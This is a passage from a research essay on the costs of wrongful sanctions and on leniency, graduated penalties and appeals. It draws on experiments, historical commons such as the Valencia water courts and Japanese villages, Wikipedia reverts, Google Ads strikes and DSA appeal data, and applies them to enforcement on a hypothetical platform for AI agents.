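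When 10% of the signals are wrong, most of the loss comes from the extra punishment. Lower contributions account for most of it only when half of the signals are wrong. These figures probably overstate chilling, because they include free riders who gave less when punishment became less accurate.

How far these results apply to a platform depends on the sanction. Punishment in these games destroys tokens, much as expelling a useful agent destroys value. If a platform collected fines and spent them on something useful, most of the loss in the third column would disappear, but the chilling effect would remain.

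### Wrongful fines and missed offenders

Because players in these games decided when to punish, the experimenters could not directly control how often innocent players were punished. *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) used automatic fines instead. In the experiment, 390 first-year economics students at the University of Copenhagen played a public goods game in groups of five. Each player paid a fine of either 60% or 80% of the tokens they kept. An 80% fine makes contributing everything the most profitable choice, while a 60% fine is slightly too low to do so.

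The researchers then introduced errors with a probability of either 25% or 50%. In one condition, an error made a player pay the full fine regardless of how much they had contributed. In the other, an error let a player pay nothing, even if they had kept everything.

In theory, both errors should weaken the incentive to contribute rather than free ride by the same amount. With an 80% fine and a 25% error rate, a full contributor expects to lose 0.25 × 16 = 4 tokens to wrongful fines. If the errors instead let offenders off, a player who keeps everything expects to save the same 4 tokens.

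The results were close to this prediction. Without errors, the 80% fine brought average contributions to 17.3 tokens out of 20. Errors reduced contributions by 23% to 42%, depending on the treatment. Wrongful fines and missed offenders reduced them by about the same amount in every treatment but one. With an 80% fine and a 50% error rate, contributions were 1.7 tokens lower under wrongful fines than under missed offenders.

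The wrongful-fine condition is the clearest evidence here that mistaken sanctions alone reduce useful behaviour, because no free rider escaped punishment and no player could punish out of spite. The researchers acknowledge that some of the decline could have come from repetition, since everyone played the error-free version first and no comparison group played it twice, but they think repetition is unlikely to account for a large part.

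*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) at first seems to contradict the finding that letting off the guilty and punishing the innocent are equally harmful. In its two studies, 192 students in Milan could steal €10 from another participant and faced a €10 fine if caught. In the first study, 48 people made decisions under every set of rules. With no errors, 29% stole. This rose to 81% when half of the thieves escaped the fine, and to 87% when half of the honest players had to pay it. In the second study, 144 people made one decision each, and the gap was wider, with 75% stealing when thieves could escape the fine and 92% when honest players could be fined.

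The difference came from how much money people had left rather than the type of error. A wrongful fine could leave an honest player with nothing, whereas a thief who escaped ended up with €20, and an extra euro usually matters more to someone who has less. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore repeated the test with different starting amounts. 94% of players stole when thieves could escape but players started with nothing, compared with 78% when honest players could be fined but started with €20. An operator with little money may likewise react more strongly to the risk of a wrongful sanction than a rich one.

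The theft game measures deterrence but not chilling, because an honest player only has to leave someone else's money alone. Its errors were also extreme. The fine equalled the amount stolen, so a thief who was caught broke even, and with errors of 50% a player never earned more by being honest.

The person who imposes the sanctions can react to errors too. Markussen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2009) in which one participant monitored the others and decided whom to punish. Contributions fell faster when contributors could be wrongly reported to the monitor as free riders than when free riders could go undetected. The two kinds of error did equal harm directly, but monitors punished less often when the accused might be innocent. Sousa (2010) found that the threat of punishment did not increase cooperation when free riders often escaped it.

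### Do people place extra weight on protecting the innocent?

In principle, the Copenhagen students considered wrongful punishment the worse error, and 58% rated a wrongful fine as unfair or very unfair, while 45% said the same of letting a free rider off.

Markussen and colleagues also asked players how much they would pay for their group to face missed offenders instead of wrongful fines, or how much they would have to receive to accept the reverse. Someone who cared only about money should value the change at the expected cost of wrongful fines. With an 80% fine and a 25% error rate, that cost was 4 tokens and the average valuation was 4.6. When the error rate was 50%, the cost rose to 8 tokens but the average valuation was only 5.5. Players who did better on a short reasoning test gave valuations closer to the expected cost.

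These valuations show no extra willingness to pay for protecting the innocent. But the stakes were a few tokens and a computer made the mistakes, so the same people might pay much more to avoid a wrongful prison sentence or the loss of a business.

### Standards of proof and who decides

Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, studied how outsiders decided whether to punish someone who might have taken another participant's money. The quality of the evidence affected their decisions, but the size of the harm and of the sanction did not. This resembles a court's fixed standard of proof more than Kaplow's rule, under which the threshold depends on the harm.

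Potential takers in the same experiment responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. If a platform required stronger evidence and so punished less often, that would make it hard to maintain deterrence by raising the penalty. However, contributions in Ambrus and Greiner's game rose when punishment became more severe, so the laboratory evidence on severity is mixed.

Requiring several people to agree is another way to reduce wrongful punishment. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) compared majority votes on punishment with individual decisions. Voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings whether or not players could observe contributions perfectly. It worked mainly by preventing players from punishing contributors out of spite, which fits the finding that contributors with correct records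 received much of the punishment.

Giving one person the sole power to punish had a more limited effect. Fischer and colleagues (2016) found in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* that it stopped the punishment of cooperative players but did not increase cooperation. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with different punishment arrangements. How much players favored central punishment depended on how well they could observe contributions and on whether people punished cooperators.

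### Waiting for a second offence

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied leniency by having 384 participants at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, each player could pay to give the other a larger benefit. The pair continued after each round with probability 7/8, so an interaction lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

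A player who always tries to cooperate has a 66% chance of at least one accidental defection in eight rounds. A partner who never forgives would therefore usually end up punishing that player.

Most people were more patient than that. The benefit of cooperating ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost. Where it was large enough for self-interested players to sustain cooperation, people still cooperated 63–77% of the time after their partner's first defection, compared with only 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Few people used ordinary tit-for-tat, but many used tit-for-two-tats, retaliating only after two defections in a row. If a partner always means to cooperate, the chance that any two consecutive moves both go wrong is only 1 in 64.

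Players also resumed cooperation in 18–33% of the rounds that followed a breakdown, compared with 6–28% in games without errors. This is the closest these experiments come to reversible exclusion, since a player withdraws cooperation and later restores it.

The strategies that earned the most were lenient, and many were also forgiving. Always defecting did poorly except when the benefit of cooperation was only 1.5 times its cost. At that ratio, no strategy could sustain cooperation, and defecting earned the most. But even when the benefit was four times the cost, people cooperated only 59% of the time with an error rate of 1/8, compared with 82% at 1/16 and 78% without errors. Leniency also left players open to exploitation by partners who defected first and cooperated later.

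The entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

Accidental defections in this game did real harm, as in Rubinstein's model, so they differ from false flags. The player who retaliated was also the victim, so the experiment does not show whether a neutral enforcer would be as patient.

### Penalties that rise with the record

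van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated sanctions with strict ones. Their participants shared a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, which people can exhaust by taking too much. Graduated sanctions, which here depended on a player's past violations, worked better than strict ones in the long term. The researchers also found partial support for letting the group choose its own system instead of imposing one.

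This result makes it less likely that a mild first penalty invites abuse. However, it concerns cooperation and does not show how many innocent players graduated sanctions would spare. Together with the poor results of regular punishment in Ambrus and Greiner's noisy game, it suggests that raising the penalty for repeat offenders may matter more than starting with a mild one, though the two games differ too much for a firm comparison.

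### Appeals

Punished players in the noisy public goods games could not appeal, so these experiments do not test whether appeals would restore contributions. They do offer some evidence on whether people would use them. The Copenhagen students were willing to pay to avoid wrongful fines, and on average they offered more when the expected loss was larger. Shavell's theory of appeals depends on innocent parties behaving roughly this way. But when errors were common, the students offered less than the protection was worth, so even a fee below that value could discourage some innocent people from appealing.

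## Field studies of shared resources

Laboratory groups play for at most a few dozen rounds, whereas some farming communities have enforced rules about shared water and forests for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compares several of these communities, which shared mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest institutions were more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Most people obeyed the rules, even though stolen water could save a season's crop and fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender could gain.

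### Ostrom's principles

Ostrom proposed eight design principles, which are features that the long-lived institutions had in common. Three concern enforcement:

- Monitoring: the people who watch the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Graduated sanctions: rule-breakers usually receive penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, either from other users or from officials who answer to them.
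- Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply in a local forum.

Ostrom's other principles are clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for most users in changing the rules, a government that lets users organise themselves and, in large systems, several layers of organisation. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

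The rules often made monitoring easy. Where farmers take turns to irrigate, the next farmer waits by the canal and can see whether the current one overruns. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey rotate between fishing sites, so the fisher whose turn it is at a site is best placed to notice if someone else has taken it. These observers see the violation directly, which is probably much stronger evidence than an automated monitor's flag.

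### The Spanish water courts

Near Valencia, farmers on each of seven canals elect a fellow farmer as syndic, an official who runs the canal and can impose fines. Anyone who objects to a fine, or accuses a neighbour, can go to a water court that has met outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings for centuries. A farmer can therefore appeal within about a week. The presiding officer questions both sides in public, without lawyers, and the syndics decide immediately. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision, so the official who imposed a fine does not judge the appeal. In nearby Murcia, the five syndics and two inspectors who sit as judges are chosen by a monthly lottery.

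Castellón had a similar system and roughly 1,000 households. Its records list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of cases involved taking water illegally, and the others included carelessness such as flooding a road. The rules allowed large fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. Ostrom estimates that farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water. With about 200 recorded thefts, the rate was 0.8%, and it would be only about 3% even if guards missed three thefts out of four.

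Two-thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once, but this doesn't show that a small fine was enough to reform them. If the fines had fallen on 1,000 households at random, nearly 80% of those fined would have had only one. Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2024), in *Water Theft as Social Insurance*, also point out that none of Castellón's repeat offenders received a large punishment, so although penalties there were low, they hardly escalated.

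Donna and Espín-Sánchez found clearer escalation in the records of 282 trials held between 1851 and 1948 in Mula, a town near Murcia. The judges were seven farmers elected by the owners of the river's water. The main evidence was a flooded field whose owner had bought no water for that time. Judges also heard from neighbours, and they acquitted farmers whose fields had flooded by accident, for instance through a rabbit hole in the canal. They convicted in 175 cases, and no other court could hear an appeal. Most of the other trials began when a farmer received too little water and the guards found no flooded field, so the number of acquittals does not measure how many accusations were false.

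A convicted farmer paid for the stolen water plus a fine. The fine averaged 5 pesetas, a labourer's daily wage, and was normally no more than 25, about a week's wage. In one trial in 1906, the judges fined first-time offenders 2 pesetas each and warned them that the next fine would be larger. Repeat offenders paid 20 to 25 pesetas, about 15 more than first-time offenders paid for the same offence. However, the records contain only seven cases of repeat offending, all second offences, so the evidence for escalation is weak. Convicted farmers were not excluded from the community and could keep buying water at auction while they paid off their fines.

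Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that the small first fine acted as insurance. A poor farmer who could not borrow money could take water to save dying trees and pay for it later. A farmer who stole without needing to would face a heavy fine if he stole again in a real emergency, and that prospect deterred casual theft. Their argument concerns guilty people with a good excuse. By "false positives" they mean needy farmers deterred from a theft that would have done more good than harm, not innocent farmers convicted by mistake.

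Small fines also work better when offenders have to give back what they took. Suppose guards detect a theft worth *b* with probability *p*, and a thief who is caught must return *b* and pay a fine *f*. Stealing does not pay if

*f* > *b*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

When guards catch 95% of thefts, the fine needs to be only about 5% of the gain to deter theft. At the 60% detection rate in the running example, the fine has to be 67% of the gain. Trial accounts from Mula suggest that thieves were very likely to be caught.

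### Japanese village commons

*Making the Commons Work* (McKean, 1992) describes three villages near Mount Fuji that shared forest and grassland. It draws partly on interviews with residents whose memories went back to the 1920s. Young men patrolled the commons in two of the villages, while anyone could report a violation in the third. Villages closed parts of the land until a set harvest day, so anyone found there earlier was plainly breaking the rules.

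The penalties rose in steps:

1. The patrol seized the offender's harvest, tools and horse. The offender could recover the tools and horse by apologising and paying a fine, usually a bottle or two of sake.
2. If the offence was more serious or the apology was inadequate, the head of the offender's household, the neighbourhood group or a temple priest had to apologise and pay a larger fine.
3. The village ostracised the offender, first socially and then economically. At its most severe, ostracism cut off irrigation water and access to the commons.
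4. The village banished the offender.

Villages rarely went beyond fines and apologies. McKean found only one case of ostracism for an offence against the commons in the three villages. It began when a former headman cut grass on a compulsory rest day and insisted that the rule did not apply to him. The penalties rose because he refused to apologise or make amends, although the original offence had not harmed the land.

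Most offenders could regain their place by apologising. Like readmission on proof of repair, this remedy suits the guilty better than the innocent, who would have to apologise for something they had not done.

Enforcers also considered why people had broken the rules. In Hirano, one of the villages, a patrol once found 30 people cutting poles before the official date because they feared losing their vegetable crops. The rule-breakers had to donate to the village school. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in Yamanaka broke the rules, and witnesses kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary.

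The villages kept fines low, but they achieved some of their compliance by threatening to punish innocent people. Groups of five to ten households were collectively responsible for one another's taxes and conduct. McKean calls this unjust but efficient, because it gave people a strong reason to police their neighbours.

Some people also used ostracism to silence or exploit others. *Ostracism in Japan* (2024) examines disputes that reached the courts and finds that most plaintiffs were victims of neighbours who used ostracism to extort property, hide wrongdoing or harass rivals. One case from 1952 involved a person who had publicised election fraud. The plaintiffs mainly wanted a court to confirm publicly that they had not misbehaved. These cases show that the local people who judge misconduct can themselves impose wrongful sanctions, and that an outside court can help repair a reputation.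 They do not show how often ostracism was unjust, because ostracised people who sue are more likely to be innocent than those who don't.

### Why start with a small penalty?

In Ostrom's explanation, people who usually obey the rules may break them in an emergency. A large fine may leave such a person resentful and less willing to comply in future, while a small one is enough of a reminder. The people who impose the fine may also want the same understanding when they are in trouble themselves.

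Ostrom borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to obey as long as they believe that most others do, but face punishment if caught cheating. A farmer caught stealing water also learns that the guards would probably catch a neighbour who tried it, which makes compliance seem less foolish, whatever the size of the fine. If someone keeps offending, Ostrom expects the community to raise the penalty, both to stop that person and to discourage imitators.

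This argument extends only partly to wrongful sanctions. A light penalty does less damage to an innocent person, but being punished for nothing shows them that the monitor makes mistakes, which could weaken confidence in the rules. Ostrom's conflict-resolution principle is more relevant. People can disagree about even a simple duty to spend a day cleaning canals, such as whether four hours counts as a day or whether a child can do the work. People who make honest mistakes need a way to explain themselves and make up for them, or they may see the rules as unfair.

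Communities did not rely on small penalties when a single offence could be disastrous. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes and take water. To prevent this, all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency ended.

### Systematic tests

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's principles against later research. They coded 91 studies and 77 cases, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed. They left out missing or unclear information, so the number of usable cases varies. They split three of the principles in two. The table gives success rates calculated from their counts. A case supports a principle if the community followed it and succeeded,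 or did not follow it and failed.

| Principle | Usable cases | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 63 | 79% | 8% | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 42 | 71% | 36% | 2.2 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 30 | 80% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Benefits proportional to contributions | 22 | 92% | 10% | 10.0 |
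| Users help change the rules | 49 | 74% | 27% | 2.8 |
| Monitors are present | 63 | 76% | 14% | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 96% | 20% | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 65% | 25% | 2.3 |
| Cheap local conflict resolution | 42 | 76% | 25% | 3.2 |
| Government lets users organise | 51 | 68% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Several layers of organisation | 51 | 68% | 36% | 2.0 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded more often than those without them, but the evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker than for most other principles. Seven of the 20 communities that had them failed. Communities with accountable monitors had the strongest record, succeeding in 27 of 28 cases.

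Graduated penalties need to be enforced as well as written into the rules. Cox and colleagues cite a study of three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Cox and colleagues also report the objection that communities with strong social ties may not need sanctions. In a district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement over water.

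In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of these cases using a stricter definition of success that excluded communities with problems of conflict or trust. Successful communities followed an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles, compared with 4.3 for the failures. The researchers conclude that the presence or absence of one principle reveals very little and that success requires clusters of them. Two principles mattered across irrigation, fishing and forestry: rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions. Graduated sanctions, which were not among them, were absent in 44% of the cases with usable information, more often than any other principle. Information on graduated sanctions was missing in 30% of all cases.

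*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) used records covering several centuries of European commons. It found that communities did not always prefer sanctions as a way to deal with free riders, and that the legal setting affected whether they used them.

### What the comparisons can establish

Ostrom chose institutions because they had lasted while others failed. Such a sample can show that low fines are compatible with centuries of cooperation, but not how many communities tried low fines and collapsed. *Comparisons of historical Dutch commons inform about the long-term dynamics* follows nine commons for an average of 380 years, but it has the same limitation because all nine were successful.

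Cox and colleagues included failures, which makes their comparison more informative. But a community with graduated sanctions usually had other strengths, so its success may have had a different cause. Cause and effect can also run the other way. A statistical study of 95 forest systems in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when their forests were already deteriorating. Success is also hard to code because researchers have no agreed definition of it, as Barnett and colleagues (2020) note in *Defining Success in the Commons*.

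More importantly for wrongful punishment, these reviews measured how well communities managed their resources, not how many innocent people they punished. The field evidence therefore supports small first penalties as part of a working system, but it doesn't show how many honest people were spared or how many offenders were let through.

### Conditions that an open network lacks

Small penalties worked in places where people knew one another and could not easily leave. An open network, which any operator's agents can join, lacks most of the conditions that helped:

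- Members stayed for life. Farmers worked the same plots for decades and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, so a bad record followed them. An agent can escape its record through an identity reset.
- Leaving was expensive. A farmer could not take irrigated land elsewhere, whereas Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, observe that people can often move between online communities, or found new ones, at little cost.
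- Evidence was easy to interpret. A horse on closed land or a flooded field left little doubt, unlike a single flag in the running example.
- Enforcers knew the offender's circumstances. They could distinguish desperation from greed, but an automated judge may see only a log of actions.
- Shame added to the fine. Without a lasting reputation at stake, a fine of 1 unit in the running example would deter only harmful acts that gain less than 0.60.
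- One offence usually did limited damage. An agent working at machine speed can commit thousands before anyone reviews the first.
- Judges and guards lived under the same rules and could lose their positions. Users of a platform usually cannot dismiss the company that runs it.

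## Records from online platforms and blockchain networks

Large online platforms lack most of these conditions too, and software makes most of their decisions. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025, and automated systems made 19.3 million of those removals. In this respect, platforms are more like a society of AI agents than a farming village is. Some platforms also publish figures on their mistakes.

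### Good-faith newcomers on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and anyone else can undo (or "revert") the edit. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. By then volunteers had built software to fight vandalism. Bots automatically reverted the most obvious damage, and programs such as Huggle showed people a queue of suspicious edits that they could reject with one click. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examined whether these rejections were driving away useful volunteers.

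The study sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who could not see the dates judged from each person's first editing session whether they were a vandal or were trying to help. A newcomer "survived" if they edited again between two and six months later.

| Good-faith newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
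| Survived | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The share of newcomers acting in good faith held steady from 2006 onwards, so a decline in newcomer quality does not explain the change. Among 1,708 good-faith newcomers, being reverted was associated with 39% lower odds of survival, after adjusting for when they joined and how much they edited. The odds were a further 88% lower if the reverter had used an automated tool, though this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about 3% to 99%). In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, which included vandals, the further reduction was 49%.

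Newcomers who contested a revert often got no answer. In 2010, editors who had reverted by hand replied to 56% of newcomers who raised the matter on an article's discussion page. Huggle users replied to 7% on average. The major bots had no way to reply, although newcomers tried to start such a discussion with a bot 2,250 times.

The study is correlational, and first-session reverts can account for only part of the decline. If every newcomer reverted in their first session had left for that reason, in both years, and those reverts had affected nobody else, the rise in reverts would have cut survival from 25.6% to about 22.3%, roughly a quarter of the actual fall. The rest must have come from other causes, such as the deletion of newcomers' articles, later reverts, increasingly complicated rules, or factors unrelated to enforcement.

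The raters' impression was that most of these reverts followed from a newcomer's misunderstanding of Wikipedia's norms, so the edit often did break a rule and the revert was not strictly a false positive. The study is therefore better evidence on harsh treatment of honest beginners than on false positives. It also measures reactions to a sanction, not chilling. Shaw and Hill later repeated some of the tests on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia and reproduced a subset of the findings, which makes it less likely that those findings were peculiar to Wikipedia.

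### Google's penalty ladder and its exception

Google Ads, the company's advertising service, uses graduated sanctions on a large scale. Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations* sets out the steps for 15 policies, including those on tobacco, clickbait and personal loans:

1. For the first violation, the advertiser gets a warning. Google rejects the ad but imposes no further penalty.
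2. If the advertiser breaks the same policy again, it gets a first strike and cannot run any ads for three days.
3. Another violation within 90 days brings a second strike and a seven-day hold.
4. Another within 90 days of the second strike brings a third, and Google suspends the account.

Suspension therefore takes four violations. In the running example, waiting for a fourth flag cut wrongful expulsions from 623 to 17, but each harmful agent committed about four times as many harmful acts.

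To end a hold, an advertiser must either fix its ads and sign a form acknowledging the strike, or appeal. If it acknowledges a first strike, its ads can run again three days after the hold began, but the strike stays on its record. If it wins an appeal, the strike is removed and the hold ends at once, but the account stays on hold while Google decides. An innocent advertiser that cannot wait for a decision therefore has a reason to admit to something it did not do, as Kaplow's work on multistage enforcement predicts.

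The ladder does not apply to egregious violations, which Google's *What happens if you violate our policies* defines as violations so serious that they are unlawful or pose significant harm to users or to the advertising system. Google suspends the account on detection, without warning, and says it does so only when nothing else would adequately prevent the harm. *Egregious violation* (Rijo, 2026) lists the policies concerned, including those on malicious software, counterfeit goods, child sexual abuse material and opening new accounts to evade a suspension. Google reinstates accounts suspended for egregious violations only in compelling circumstances, such as a mistake on its part.

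This matches the theory that grave offences should skip the early steps, but a graver accusation does not come with better evidence. An advertiser wrongly accused of clickbait loses very little, while one wrongly accused of selling counterfeits loses its account. Google also has some choice over which violations count as egregious. Rijo notes that dishonest pricing is egregious in Merchant Center, Google's service for shop listings, but that the same pricing policy carries a seven-day warning in Google Ads. Neither of Google's policy pages gives an error rate for either track, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest advertisers the graduated penalties protect from wrongful suspension.

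When Google suspends an advertiser's account, it also suspends related accounts, such as those that share a payment method, and any new accounts the advertiser opens. This makes an identity reset harder, but it also means that one mistake can suspend many accounts. Suppose an operator in the running example runs 50 honest agents on one payment card, and a flag on any of them removes them all. The chance of losing all 50 in a single round is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

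### How often appeals succeed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, first with the platform and then before an independent out-of-court body. Platforms must also publish the results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them.

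In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the official reports for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms had fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcome they disclosed. Reversal rates varied greatly between services.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
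| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

Maynard suggests that marketplaces have high rates because they restore many product listings after a second review. YouTube has the lowest rate in the table. It also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, more than 90% of all such suspensions that platforms reported. Punishing weak appeals is another way to discourage them, but it also penalizes honest users if the platform misjudges which appeals are weak.

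Few people go on to an out-of-court body. Maynard counts about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the half-year, 85.5% of them against the platform. Many of those decisions were defaults, so the percentage is weaker evidence of platform error than it appears.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions that the Dublin-based body issued between April 2025 and March 2026. Users won 88% of them. In 7,378 of these cases, the platform had failed to hand over the disputed content, so the centre found for the user without reviewing it. Users won 59% of the 2,907 cases the centre could review. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found 84.4% of the platforms' decisions unjustified overall and 72.1%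 where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and so have an interest in showing that such bodies are needed.

The 59% combines three kinds of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the content removals it reviewed and 35% of the account suspensions. In disputes over missed offenders, where a user had reported content and the platform had left it up, it sided with the user 63% of the time. Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* reports that campaign groups submitted large batches of hate speech cases. These groups presumably choose clear examples, so the higher rate does not show that platforms are too lenient more often than too harsh.

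Account suspensions are the closest parallel to expelling an agent, but the evidence on them is the most limited. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, but platforms supplied the evidence in fewer than 150. Some platforms told the centre that they could not find the content that had supposedly broken the rules.

Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions are not binding. At User Rights, platforms' final handling of cases matched the recommendation about 65% of the time, with TikTok near 90% and Meta's platforms around 13%. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, so even a successful user may have lost two months of business.

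### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that the law provides. The reversal rate can differ greatly from the platform's actual error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those it has sanctioned.

Take a platform that imposes one million sanctions. Five per cent of the users appeal, and 30% of those appeals succeed. That makes 50,000 appeals and 15,000 reversals. If the reviewer is always right, at least 15,000 of the sanctions were wrongful, which is 1.5% of the total. But nobody has looked at the 950,000 sanctions without an appeal. If all of those were wrongful too, the total would be 965,000, or 96.5%. In general, if a share *a* of users appeal and a share *v* of appeals succeed, the true error rate *e* lies within

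*a* × *v* ≤ *e* ≤ *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*).

To narrow the range, the platform has to know who appeals. Let *k* be how many times more likely a wrongly sanctioned user is to appeal than a rightly sanctioned one. The odds of a wrongful sanction among appellants are *k* times the odds among all sanctioned users, so

*e* / (1 − *e*) = (0.30 / 0.70) / *k*.

| Wrongly sanctioned users are this much likelier to appeal (*k*) | True error rate | Wrongly sanctioned users who appeal |
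|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% | 3% |
| Equally likely | 30% | 5% |
| 5 times | 7.9% | 19% |
| 10 times | 4.1% | 37% |
| 20 times | 2.1% | 71% |

The error rate equals the reversal rate only if innocence has no effect on whether users appeal. If appeals work as they do in Shavell's theory, innocent users are far more likely to appeal than guilty ones, and the reversal rate greatly overstates the error rate. If innocent users have given up on appeals, the reversal rate understates the error rate.

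Reviewer mistakes loosen the bounds further. If two-thirds of appellants are innocent, a reviewer who overturns 40% of wrongful sanctions and 10% of correct ones will reverse 30% of appeals. A reviewer who grants 30% of appeals at random will produce the same reversal rate regardless of how many appellants are innocent.

A better method is to recheck a random sample of all sanctions, including those that nobody contested. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company does this for Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers relabel a sample of removed content, sometimes in pairs with a third person to settle disagreements, and Meta calculates the share of removals that were correct. By the end of the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put that share at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly 8–9% of removals were wrong. Maynard's figures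 for the large social platforms show reversals in 30–46% of complaints. The two sets of figures cover different regions and periods, and Meta assesses its own decisions, but one would expect a gap of this size if innocent users appeal more often.

TikTok's figures are further apart. It reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025, while Social Media Today quotes its statement that 97.6% of its automated decisions in that half-year were confirmed as correct. For both figures to describe the same decisions, wrongly sanctioned users would have to be about 35 times as likely to appeal as correctly sanctioned ones. That is possible, but TikTok's reviewers may also side with appellants in unclear cases, or its check on automated decisions may miss some errors.

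Interpreting even a sound error rate requires knowing its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Because Meta removed less than 1% of content overall, 8–9% of its removals could still be wrong. Similarly, the monitor in the running example flags only 2% of honest acts, yet 62% of its flags are wrong. The 2% is the relevant rate for an honest agent deciding whether to act, and the 62% for a platform deciding how far to trust a flag.

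An average across all violations can also hide low accuracy on some of them. Spam made up about 46% of Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. With that mix, if 99% of spam removals but only 84% of other removals were correct, the overall figure would still be 91%. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) gives this as the reason the company measures precision separately for each kind of violation before it estimates the number of wrongful removals.

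Random checks cost little compared with appeals. If the true error rate is near 9%, about 3,150 randomly chosen cases would be enough to estimate it within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A platform for AI agents could afford that even if it had to pay people to check the cases. The sample would not reveal missed offenders, so the platform would also need to sample conduct it had not acted against. Meta takes this kind of sample to estimate how common violating content remains on its services.

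### Account bans without a human review

In March 2026 Meta said it would let AI do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Some months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases that the *New York Times* investigated. One involved Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud. It rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review.

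Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. In a case like this, a monitor can correctly flag an account and the platform can still punish the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper stepped in.

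More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta says that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts a newspaper asked about. Meta may be right about the mistakes, since a petition and five accounts are not enough to establish an error rate.

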